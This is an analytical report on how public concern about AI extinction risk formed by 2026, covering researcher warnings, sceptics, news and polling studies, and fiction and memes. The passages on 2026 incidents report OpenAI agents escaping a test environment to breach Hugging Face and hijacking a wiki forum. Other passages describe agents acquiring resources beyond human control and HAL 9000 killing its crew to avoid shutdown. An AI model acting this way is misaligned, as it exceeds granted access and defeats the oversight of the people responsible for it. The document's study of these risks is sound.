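By 2026, people inside AI companies were focusing on the automation of AI research. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argue that AI may soon do much of the work of improving AI, so its capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They add that society might then need time to catch up, but that no company or country can slow down alone without falling behind its competitors. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development.

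The statement does not mention extinction, and its signatories raised a range of concerns in their comments. Dawn Song worried about misuse, pointing to AI agents that can find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Laura Weidinger objected to a "mindless race" without assurances about safety, governance or the public interest.

*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, August 2026), which reports on interviews with 25 AI researchers, concludes that researchers at the top companies worry more about the automation of their own job than of any other. Many researchers find automated research so worrying because, if each generation of AI helps to build the next, a flaw in one system's goals may pass to its successors before anyone notices it (Fortune, 2026). This reason is almost absent from the public's answers to Pew's open question, and none of the main categories concerned AI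 that improves itself.

Individual warnings became blunter in September. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). He thought the industry was rushing towards superintelligence without having absorbed what was at stake for civilisation (Chivers, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026). The researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies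 rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) summarises an essay in which Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, imagined agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control.

Three reasons recur in these warnings: AI may soon improve faster than people can follow, nobody can yet guarantee that it will do what its developers intend, and competition discourages caution. Misuse also comes up often, usually alongside these reasons.

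Some people who are unsure about the danger still worry because the stakes are high. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) discusses the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal and then left mathematics to work on AI safety. Tsimerman was very worried about extinction, and also saw little future in the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. Gowers, a mathematician who had long worried more about climate change, was undecided but agreed to advise Tsimerman's new institute. He reasoned that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives on average (0.001 × about 8.2 billion people). This conclusion depends on whether their work would lower the probability at all, which nobody has measured.

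Critics sometimes dismiss such warnings as marketing, because saying a product could end the world makes it sound powerful. This explanation doesn't fit a resignation like Coxon's well, but it is more plausible for executives, who might gain from rules that also restrain their rivals. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic". An argument made from a suspicious motive should be checked carefully, but it can still be right.

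### The sceptics' reasons

The phrase "normal technology" comes from a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, so they don't mean that it is trivial. They argue that a technology changes the world only when people put it to use, and that this takes decades because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. For example, a hospital will not let a program prescribe drugs just because it passed an exam.

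Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a system, however intelligent, can do great damage only if it has access to money, machines or weapons, and that people can limit that access. They expect companies to test systems in minor roles before trusting them with important ones, so people would probably discover a system's dangerous goals early. They propose controls that engineers already use elsewhere, such as monitoring, audits and automatic shutdowns. Inequality and the concentration of power are among the dangers they take most seriously, and they fear that drastic measures against superintelligence, such as restricting AI to a few companies, would make both worse.

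Other sceptics have simpler objections. Several experts in Field's survey doubted that current methods can produce AGI, and one complained that forecasters "extrapolate naively" from a few data points. In a survey cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% of 475 members of a leading AI association thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Another expert in Field's survey thought "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" were a more pressing danger than evil AI. The UCL respondents gave similar reasons. One worried about people using much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit, not about a rogue superintelligence.

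The two sides disagree most directly about speed. If AI changes the world only as fast as hospitals and banks adopt it, people will have time to find and fix its faults. But an AI company can automate its own research without waiting for others to adopt AI, which is why the employees' statement focuses on automated research. Sceptics can answer that even an automated laboratory needs chips, electricity and time for experiments. How much these needs would slow it down is a factual question that opinion surveys can't settle.

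Recent events provide some evidence for each side. Axios reports that OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents obtained access that nobody had meant to give them, which is some evidence against the view that people can keep AI safe by limiting its power. But people detected the breach, and OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its model development. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a company to learn from an accident in this way.

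People can oppose slowing AI down without doubting that it is dangerous. Axios quotes the US Treasury's objection that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* describe the same competitive pressure but cite it as the reason to seek an international agreement.

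## News coverage, incidents and public warnings: do they change opinion?

In experiments, people who have just read about the danger of extinction rate it slightly higher than people who have not. This effect is much harder to find in national polls. During 2026, AI agents broke into a company's systems and industry leaders called for slower development. Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac repeated questions over those months and found little change in opinion.

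### How much of the news is about extinction

Critics of AI reporting make opposite complaints. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes computer scientists who complain in private about relentlessly negative stories of "killer robots". It also cites Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes about an "AI panic" in which journalists emphasize claims about extinction. Other critics, as its title indicates, think reporters repeat the industry's promises too readily.

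Researchers can check such complaints with a content analysis, in which they sort articles by fixed rules and count the results. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined 42,853 English-language articles published by outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out 16,312 that reported some harm from AI and sorted the harms into categories. Existential risk, which included loss of control, appeared in 7.2% of these articles, compared with about 25% for economic risks, 18.5% for deception and manipulation, 13.6% for privacy problems and 13.0% for discrimination.

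Existential risk accounts for just under 3% of all 42,853 articles. Someone who read one of these articles every day would have come across the subject about ten times a year. That is often enough to make a regular reader aware of the idea, though the subject was far from dominating the news.

GPT-4o made many mistakes in this study, averaging 0.60 on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, where 1 is perfect. For existential risk, it found at least 70% of the cases human coders had identified. Even if it missed the other 30% and raised no false alarms, the true share would be only about 10%. The sample also leaves out paywalled articles, and so probably much of the best-known press.

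*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used the same database, period and AI model to study news in six countries, so its results are not independent evidence. However, its categories were easier for the model to apply, and the model scored 0.90. Among US articles about harm, 37.3% covered socioeconomic and environmental risks, 31.1% malicious use, 20.0% the safety and failures of AI systems, and 19.5% misinformation. Stories about extinction would mostly fall under safety and failures, which also includes stories about chatbots with weak safeguards.

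Within that category, right-leaning US outlets wrote more about mass harm and extinction, and left-leaning ones wrote more about unreliable products. Worldwide, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles about harm and 6.8% of left-leaning outlets'. In 2023, US conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals about AI ending humanity, but by 2026 liberals were much more worried. The 2026 result is the opposite of what we would expect if readers simply absorbed the emphasis of this coverage.

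Several smaller studies looked at how coverage changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) used software to identify sentences describing situations such as warnings or risks. The share of articles with at least one danger-related description rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and more articles mentioned "AI risks" without explaining them. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that most articles in Sweden made no central argument about risk, and that articles about short-term risks increased more than those about long-term ones. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* examined 1,466 news items and found that the tone moved the other way, from concern to optimism.

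Two studies of prominent newspapers suggest that existential fears can appear in stories about something else. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that three US dailies were generally cautious and wrote more about everyday uses and current effects of AI than about speculative futures. But the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports on another study of three newspapers, all of which commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate impacts. A count of the harms that articles discuss could miss such a comparison in an article about, say, export rules.

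The most recent figures come from *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), in which the media-analysis firm CARMA analysed 6,006 articles published by 500 leading outlets between January and June 2026. Of the mentions of opportunities or risks, 67% were of opportunities, down from 72% in 2025. Negative coverage rose from 13% to 28%, and positive coverage fell from 57% to 47%. CARMA tracked 16 storylines, including "AI as an existential threat". The four most common instead presented AI as a productivity miracle, a technology in need of guardrails, a trusted partner and an arms race. Job losses made up 13% of the objections to AI, more than any other specific issue.

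Extinction therefore did not dominate the news from 2022 to mid-2026. It may have come closer to doing so in September 2026, when On the Media's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026) described a "feverish debate" over the dangers of AI, but none of these counts covers that month.

### Whether people worry about what the news covers

In 1972, the communication researchers Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced agenda-setting theory, the idea that news coverage influences which issues people consider important. If this influence explained the reasons people give for worrying about AI, the most common reasons should be those that the news covers most.

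News coverage is a poor match for the worries people describe in their own words. Of the harms Allaham and colleagues categorized, over-reliance on AI and the loss of human agency received the least coverage, appearing in 9.3% of articles about harm. Yet dependence, laziness and lost thinking skills were the most common reasons for concern Americans gave Pew in June 2025. Jobs and misuse, which journalists covered far more, came lower. When pollsters supply a list, however, jobs and misinformation tend to come first, much as they do in the news.

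One possible explanation is that people recognise the dangers they have read about when a pollster names them, but draw on their own lives when asked to name one themselves. A teacher, for example, can see at work that pupils have stopped writing their own essays, without reading about it in the news. The comparison is rough, though, because the articles end eight months before Pew's survey, and stories about students and chatbots may have become more common in between.

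Trust in AI hasn't followed the tone of the news either. The share of people who trusted AI rose from 26% to 30% in Sanchis's surveys while negative coverage more than doubled. The latest survey covered 6,300 people in 19 countries. Sanchis suggests that everyday experience with AI now shapes opinion more than headlines do. But the average combines countries as different as Indonesia and Germany, so trust may have fallen in some of them. Respondents also may not have read the outlets in the analysis. CARMA also sells communication advice, and the report's recommendations are for people who want AI to look trustworthy.

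### Whether extinction headlines distract from other harms

Critics of the AI Impacts survey objected that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made a similar objection, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this objection in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, either about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

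Participants then answered up to three questions: whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The first experiment, in February 2024, asked 3,000 Americans only about capability. Hoes and Gilardi realised that its wording mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about likelihood and impact separately. In June they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions.

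The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. A dagger marks effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, a few would probably look true by chance.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28† | Not reported | +0.25† |
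| AI can cause existential harm (1–10) | Not asked | Not asked | +0.31 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18† | Not reported | +0.12 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | Not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made existential harm seem slightly more plausible. A rise of 0.28 points is 7% of the range of a five-point scale. In February, the same headlines also made immediate harms seem more plausible, the opposite of what we would expect if they distracted people from those harms. In June, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, regardless of what they had read.

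The best evidence for distraction is the drop of 0.42 in May, when people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (*p* = 0.051). The larger June experiment found no such drop. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small distraction effect but not with one as large as May's. The experiments also differed in ways that might matter, since in May half of the participants were British and each person rated only one statement of each kind instead of all of them. The phrase "do not distract" in the article's title is therefore a little too strong. Hoes and Gilardi's more cautious conclusion, that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, fits the results better.

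All the participants came from Prolific, and the samples were balanced only for ideology and gender. Participants answered in the same session, so it's unknown whether the effect lasted even a day. The questions were about what AI might do, not about how worried people felt. Since the control group read nothing, part of the effect could come from reading any alarming text about AI.

The experiments also can't test whether talk of extinction crowds out other problems, such as biased software, in news coverage and parliamentary hearings. Readers can worry about both at once, but newspapers have limited front-page space and committees can hold only so many hearings. Critics may therefore be right about editors and politicians even if readers' opinions stay the same.

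### Longer messages and the Harvard talk

In other experiments with short texts, neither Travis M.'s vivid descriptions of AI's dangers nor Field's four texts clearly changed opinions. These results don't contradict Hoes and Gilardi's. Field had only about 28 people per text. Hoes and Gilardi had about 750 to 1,200 per group, assuming equal group sizes, and so could detect a much smaller effect.

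*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* examined a stronger message, an hour-long event with a speaker who believes the danger is real. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

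About 180 people attended, and 89 of them filled in matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but people chose from wide bands and this was a move of only one band. Most people (54 of the 89) stayed in the same band, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

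People who knew less about the subject changed their minds more. The average estimate rose by 12 points among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments before, by 10 among those with moderate knowledge, and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event. Someone surprised by the arguments might have concluded that they had known little beforehand, which would exaggerate the pattern.

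The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who choose to spend an evening on this subject may be easier to persuade than most, or they may have less room to become more worried. The result doesn't show how much the same talk would change a typical American's opinion.

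The study also had no control group. Some people would have changed their answers on a second attempt without hearing any talk, and others may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. The organisers could have estimated the first effect by drawing lots for seats and surveying the people who missed out. It would also have helped if someone other than the speaker had co-written the study. Even so, 29 people moved up and only 6 moved down, so the event probably persuaded some of them.

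If people new to the arguments react most, warnings should have less effect as the arguments become familiar. Many Americans first heard such warnings in 2026, so that year is a useful but imperfect test.

### The events and polls of 2026

The breach at Hugging Face became public in July, when OpenAI announced that two of its models were responsible (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment*, 2026). Stimson reported in *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* (2026) that OpenAI had taken days to notice. A second incident became public in September, when Collins reported in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (2026) that an OpenAI agent had hijacked the forum. The warnings from researchers and company leaders followed within about two weeks.

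| Date in 2026 | Event or poll |
|---|---|
| March | Reuters/Ipsos starts asking whether AI's impact on society is positive or negative; Quinnipiac publishes its first AI poll of the year on March 30 |
| July 22–24 | News outlets report the breach at Hugging Face and OpenAI's delay in noticing it |
| August | Reuters/Ipsos: 36% say AI's impact is negative |
| September 7 | TechRadar reports the hijacked wiki forum |
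| First half of September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic; other researchers and company leaders give public warnings |
| September 17–20 | Reuters/Ipsos: 39% say AI's impact is negative |
| September 18–21 | YouGov finds concerns "rising quickly" |
| September 30 | Quinnipiac: 53% expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, "little changed" from March |
| October 8 | AP-NORC: 64% say AI is developing too fast |

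One of the researchers was Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist who put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next decade above 10%. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* reports a September poll in which 69% said they had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. The true figure is probably lower, because some people say they follow news they have barely heard of.

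The "new high" in that poll is a rise of three points, from 36% in August to 39% in September. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was about as accurate, the margin of error for the difference is about 4.2 points (√(3² + 3²)), so there may have been no rise at all. A record high is also weak evidence of a change. If Reuters/Ipsos had asked the question every month since March, September's result would be the highest of the seven about one time in seven even if opinion never changed.

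If the rise was real and the news caused all of it, about four of every 100 people who had followed the calls by heads of AI companies for their own industry to slow down would have started to call AI's impact negative. This figure comes from dividing the 3-point rise by the 69% of people who had followed the calls (3 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 4.3).

Quinnipiac asked its question over a longer period, starting before the Hugging Face breach. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good than harm, almost the same as in March. But the question would not detect a change among people who may have concluded that AI agents are dangerous to humanity without expecting them to make their daily lives any worse.

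YouGov's finding of quickly rising concern may differ because its September poll asked how serious AI's risks are, and people can change their minds about that without changing their view of AI's effect on their own lives. Yes-or-no totals also miss changes in how strongly people feel. Someone who was mildly negative about AI in March and frightened of it by September would count as one negative answer in each poll.

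Pew's June survey showed that many people already had a negative view of AI before these events. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) covers five recent surveys with different wording, all of which show more negative than positive views. The summer's news therefore can't be the main cause of Americans' negative attitude to AI.

The polls make it unlikely that the incidents and warnings quickly and greatly worsened people's general opinion of AI. They can't rule out a small effect, or a larger one on specific fears such as loss of control. News might also have kept concern high when it would otherwise have fallen, for instance as more people found AI useful.

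The cause of any change in opinion is also hard to identify. The incidents, resignations and calls for a slowdown came so close together that no poll separates their effects. During the same period, candidates were arguing about data centres before the November elections, and President Trump was publicly opposing a slowdown. Public opinion may also have influenced company leaders, who can read polls and may find it easier to ask for regulation once voters want it.

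Researchers would learn more by asking the same people specifically about loss of control before and after the next incident, and again a few months later to see whether any change lasted.

### Whether the warnings are sincere

A warning may have less effect on people who think the speaker stands to gain from it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that talk of extinction can advertise the technology as extraordinarily powerful. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accuses the industry of persuading the press to publish "hyperbolic doomsday gibberish", but also thinks that companies' rush to adopt poorly made AI could kill people on a large scale. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, makes the political argument that presenting a choice between apocalypse and salvation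 distracts people from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

Other critics suspect that companies want regulation to hold back their rivals, and a slowdown that applied to everyone would keep the leading companies ahead. Neither motive fits academics or people who have resigned, like Coxon, so the dispute is mainly about chief executives.

Coverage from before September gives little support to the idea that the industry promoted AI mainly through fear. In Sanchis's analysis of early 2026, articles that quoted chief executives were more positive than those quoting any other group, and mostly concerned productivity, innovation and growth. *Disappointment or hype?* similarly found that coverage was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors.

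But a reputation for caution can be valuable. Anthropic's share of the coverage of AI companies rose from 4% to 17%, which Sanchis attributes to the company's disputes with the US government over military AI and export controls. Sanchis recommends that other companies learn from this. A company can benefit from a warning it believes, so the benefit doesn't show that the warning is insincere.

Pollsters do not seem to have asked Americans directly whether they think the companies' warnings are sincere. The closest evidence comes from the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which most people said AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% said slower development would be good, while 13% said it would be bad. People who dismissed the danger as advertising would have little reason to want more protection from it, though some respondents may have been thinking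 of other harms, such as fraud or lost jobs.

Distrust of AI companies evidently doesn't stop people from fearing what those companies build. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, at least 47% of Americans both distrusted the leaders of AI companies and were concerned about human survival. They may have found the warnings convincing despite distrusting the source, heard them from someone else, or already been afraid. An experiment could help separate these explanations by attributing the same warning to a chief executive, a former employee or a professor. In Sanchis's surveys, academics were the most trusted of these sources on AI, and chief executives were among the least trusted.

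## Fiction, thought experiments and memes: how far they reach and what they change

Many people know stories about machines that turn on their makers, but a survey experiment found that reminding Americans of such films did not increase their opposition to robotic weapons. Thought experiments and online memes about AI probably reach far fewer people. Even on LessWrong, the forum where the thought experiment Roko's basilisk first appeared, about four in five readers who answered a question about it said it had never made them anxious.

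A film or meme drives concern about AI only if people come across it, remember the idea, believe something about AI because of it, and worry more as a result. Some people drop out at each step. Suppose 60% of adults have seen a film about a murderous computer and half of them still remember the idea. If a fifth of those think real AI is more dangerous because of it, and half of that group worry more, the film has made 3% of adults more worried (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5). People can also forget a film but keep a belief they got from it, so asking them what they remember will miss part of its effect.

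### Films and novels

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a 1968 film by Stanley Kubrick and a novel by Arthur C. Clarke, the spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, kills most of the crew after learning that they may disconnect it. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and builds robots to hunt the survivors.

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal described eight possible futures with AI to 1,078 people in the UK and asked which ones respondents had heard about in the media or in conversation. Forty-four percent had heard that computers might become more powerful than humans, compared with 55% who had heard that people might come to rely too much on machines and lose their place in jobs and relationships, and 53% who had heard that AI might make daily life easier.

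People did not need to have heard a story to find it worrying. Only 20% had heard that people might come to prefer AI's company to that of other humans, but 51% were concerned about it, while 45% were concerned about computers becoming more powerful than humans. Men were more likely than women to have heard about powerful computers (48% and 39%), which may be because science fiction has mostly targeted male readers and viewers. In later American surveys, however, women were slightly more worried about AI than men. If familiarity with the story were a strong cause of worry, men should be more worried, unless another factor hides the effect.

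Few people mention fiction when they describe AI. Cave and colleagues asked respondents how they would explain AI to a friend. A quarter of the 622 answers mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. Two of those named *The Terminator*, and six named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because the question contained its title. Fiction may have influenced more answers than these 14, since films usually give AI a body and some people who wrote "robots" may have got the image from a film, though they may also have been thinking of factory machines.

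An American study found similar results. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 11,790 metaphors for AI between May 2023 and August 2024 by asking people to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". They sorted most of the answers into 20 groups. In the largest, people compared AI to a tool (10%), a brain (10%) or a search engine (9%). Another 8% compared it to a robot, with some naming the Terminator, and this comparison became more common over the period. None of the 20 groups was a thought experiment or an internet meme, though about a tenth of the answers fitted no group and could include a few.

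Most of the robots in these answers were not frightening. Cheng and colleagues used software to score each metaphor for warmth, or how friendly and well-intentioned it made AI seem. The average score was positive for every group except the smallest (0.5%), which compared AI to a thief. One participant compared AI to a robot that processes information but has no feelings. The 8% is therefore a high estimate of how many people openly describe AI as a film villain. We can learn little from it about how many have absorbed a fear from films without mentioning it.

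### The killer-robot experiment

The most direct test of fiction's influence concerns autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and the campaigners' opponents complain that the phrase exploits fears from films. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this claim in an experiment published in 2018, which they summarise in Good Authority.

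Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so only the first half had just been reminded of the films. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's views. Neither the reminder nor the name made a significant difference in the sample as a whole.

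Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a great deal of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and more strongly so when the questions about films came first. They found this only among the most devoted fans. Few respondents cited science fiction when explaining their views in their own words, and most gave moral or tactical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had found equal support for a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons when the question described it that way and when it used the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots".

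The experiment could have missed a modest effect. With about 500 people in each half, the margin of error for a difference between two percentages is about 6 points (1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / 500) ≈ 0.06), so a 3-point rise in opposition from the reminder would probably not have been detected.

A more serious limitation is that most people in both halves had presumably known such films for years. Reminding people of the films had little immediate effect, but the experiment can't show what Americans would think of armed robots if nobody had ever made *The Terminator*. Researchers could look for people who have never seen such a film, though these people would probably be unusual in other ways too.

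Other studies suggest that science fiction can make technology more attractive. Several surveys have found that Americans who watch more of it are more supportive of AI, gene editing and other new technologies. A fan might oppose armed robots but welcome most of the other technologies the genre depicts. People who already like technology may also choose to watch more science fiction, so the films may not have changed their minds.

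In a German experiment, some participants watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role, and others watched a different film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots afterwards, and people who understood the robots better tended to feel closer to them. These results make it hard to assume that more science fiction means more worry, but they don't rule out frightening films as a cause of fear, because a film about a sympathetic robot may have a different effect from one about Skynet.

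Fiction may influence what people expect more than how worried they are. *Learning From Fiction* (2009), which discusses research in cognitive and social psychology, argues that stories can affect which future developments people consider likely and how much weight they give to the risks. When a pollster mentions dangerous AI, someone who has seen *The Terminator* might picture a robot army, while an equally worried person who hasn't seen it might picture a hacked power station.

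### The paperclip maximiser, p(doom) and the shoggoth

In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It converts the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips or the means of producing them. The story illustrates how an AI could destroy humanity without hating anyone, because people are made of material it can use and they might try to switch it off. In *Universal Paperclips*, a popular browser game from 2017, players take the role of the AI.

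"P(doom)" uses the mathematical notation for a probability and began as half-joking shorthand among people who discuss AI risk online. Someone who says "my p(doom) is 10%" means they see a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe. They may mean extinction or something milder, over any period of time, so two people who give the same number can disagree about the risk.

A shoggoth is a shapeless monster covered in eyes, from H. P. Lovecraft's 1936 novella *At the Mountains of Madness*. In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's release, a Twitter user posted a drawing of one wearing a smiley-face mask. The monster represents a language model trained on an enormous amount of text, and the mask represents the further training that makes it polite. The drawing expresses the worry that nobody knows what is behind the friendly manner.

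These ideas seem to have a limited reach, judging by how well people know the vocabulary and leading figures of AI. At NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, Leo Gao of the blog nablatheta stopped 38 people in 2024 and asked what "AGI" stood for. Only 63% knew that it meant artificial general intelligence. When Gao asked people on the street, hardly anyone knew. AGI appears often in news about AI companies, so "shoggoth" and "paperclip maximiser" are probably even less familiar.

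Gao also polled Americans and found that 91% knew who Elon Musk was, 36% could say what Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was known for, and 7% could do the same for Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024 and is among the scientists who have warned most prominently about AI. This suggests that, despite news about AI's dangers, most people know little about who is giving the warnings.

That figure is still an imperfect guide to the reach of a thought experiment. People can know about Frankenstein's monster without having heard of Mary Shelley, and a player of *Universal Paperclips* may never have heard of Bostrom. Search statistics are also imperfect, because Google Trends measures interest in a phrase relative to that phrase's own peak, so a score of 100 may represent thousands of people or millions.

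Some writers evidently expect readers to know the paperclip story. Felton's (2025) *Roko's Basilisk*, an article for the popular science site IFLScience, ends with a joke that a future AI might wipe people out to make paperclips, and doesn't explain the reference. Yet most of the experts in Field's survey were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the principle behind the story, though some of them may know the story without the term.

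Researchers can use P(doom) as a survey question. Gao asked 21 people at another AI conference, ICLR 2025, for their P(doom), and the median was 10% and the mean 18.7%. The sample is far too small to represent the field, and the answers can't show whether the phrase made anyone more afraid. The phrase may only give people who are already worried a quick way to compare views, and its joking tone may make the subject feel less serious.

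Even if such ideas reached everyone, they might not move many people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising people in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and to children were the strongest. A message could frighten people and still do badly in this test, because mobilising people is harder than worrying them. But all three memes are mainly about extinction or loss of control, so they are less likely to mobilise people than a story about the risk a chatbot poses to a child.

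In many folk tales, a genie grants a wish exactly as worded and ruins the person who made it. These older stories may already express part of the paperclip maximiser's lesson. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, about 4% of participants compared AI to a genie or a similar mystical figure, such as a wizard or fortune-teller. Most of them were thinking of AI's seemingly magical abilities rather than the danger of a badly worded wish.

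### How Roko's basilisk spread

On 23 July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a future superintelligence, otherwise benevolent, might punish people who knew about it but did not do enough to help create it. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical reptile that can kill with a glance, because simply knowing about the argument would supposedly put a person in danger.

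*Roko's basilisk*, LessWrong's history of the episode, quotes the posts at length. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, called Roko an idiot in an angry comment, deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the subject. He later said that Roko's version was obviously wrong but that some variant might work, and that people should not publish ideas they think could harm their readers.

The ban drew attention to the argument. Within a few months, an anonymous editor described the affair on RationalWiki, a website that criticises pseudoscience, and claimed that LessWrong's users "really do believe that". Those users couldn't explain their views on their own forum, so RationalWiki remained the main source for several years. In 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk, and *Slate* published an article titled "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

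A pun brought the thought experiment to a different audience. The musician Grimes included a character called "Rococo Basilisk" in a 2015 music video. In 2018 Elon Musk thought of the same pun, found that Grimes had already used it, and got in touch. Grimes said Musk was the first person in three years to understand it, which suggests that few viewers recognised the reference, though this is only one person's recollection. When the couple appeared together in public, The Conversation and other outlets explained the thought experiment to readers who may have been more interested in the relationship.

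The basilisk has since appeared in YouTube explainers, a play in Washington, and a 2025 episode of *Black Mirror*. View counts for the videos don't measure how many people believed the argument. For many, the basilisk is mainly a joke. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a blog post, calls it "basically a meme used to mock" LessWrong or tech geeks in general. Someone who first hears about the basilisk as a joke may think less of people who worry about AI.

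In 2025, after prosecutors charged people linked to a small group called the Zizians with murder, *The New York Times* reported that the group's central figure, Ziz LaSota, had been preoccupied with the basilisk. It quoted a blog post in which LaSota feared being "tortured until the end of the universe" by a coalition of unfriendly AIs for trying to save the world.

LaSota's fear differed from Roko's argument, in which a friendly AI punishes people for doing too little to save the world. The report is evidence that ideas like these preoccupied one person. It doesn't show that they led to any of the violence, or that they are common among people who worry about AI.

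### Accounts of mass panic

Popular accounts often exaggerate how much distress the original post caused. *Slate* wrote that it gave several LessWrong users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown, and *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* repeats the claim. Roko had mentioned only one person, at an AI research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, who was "severely worried" and had terrible nightmares. Felton attributes this remark to Yudkowsky, who was quoting Roko to reply to him.

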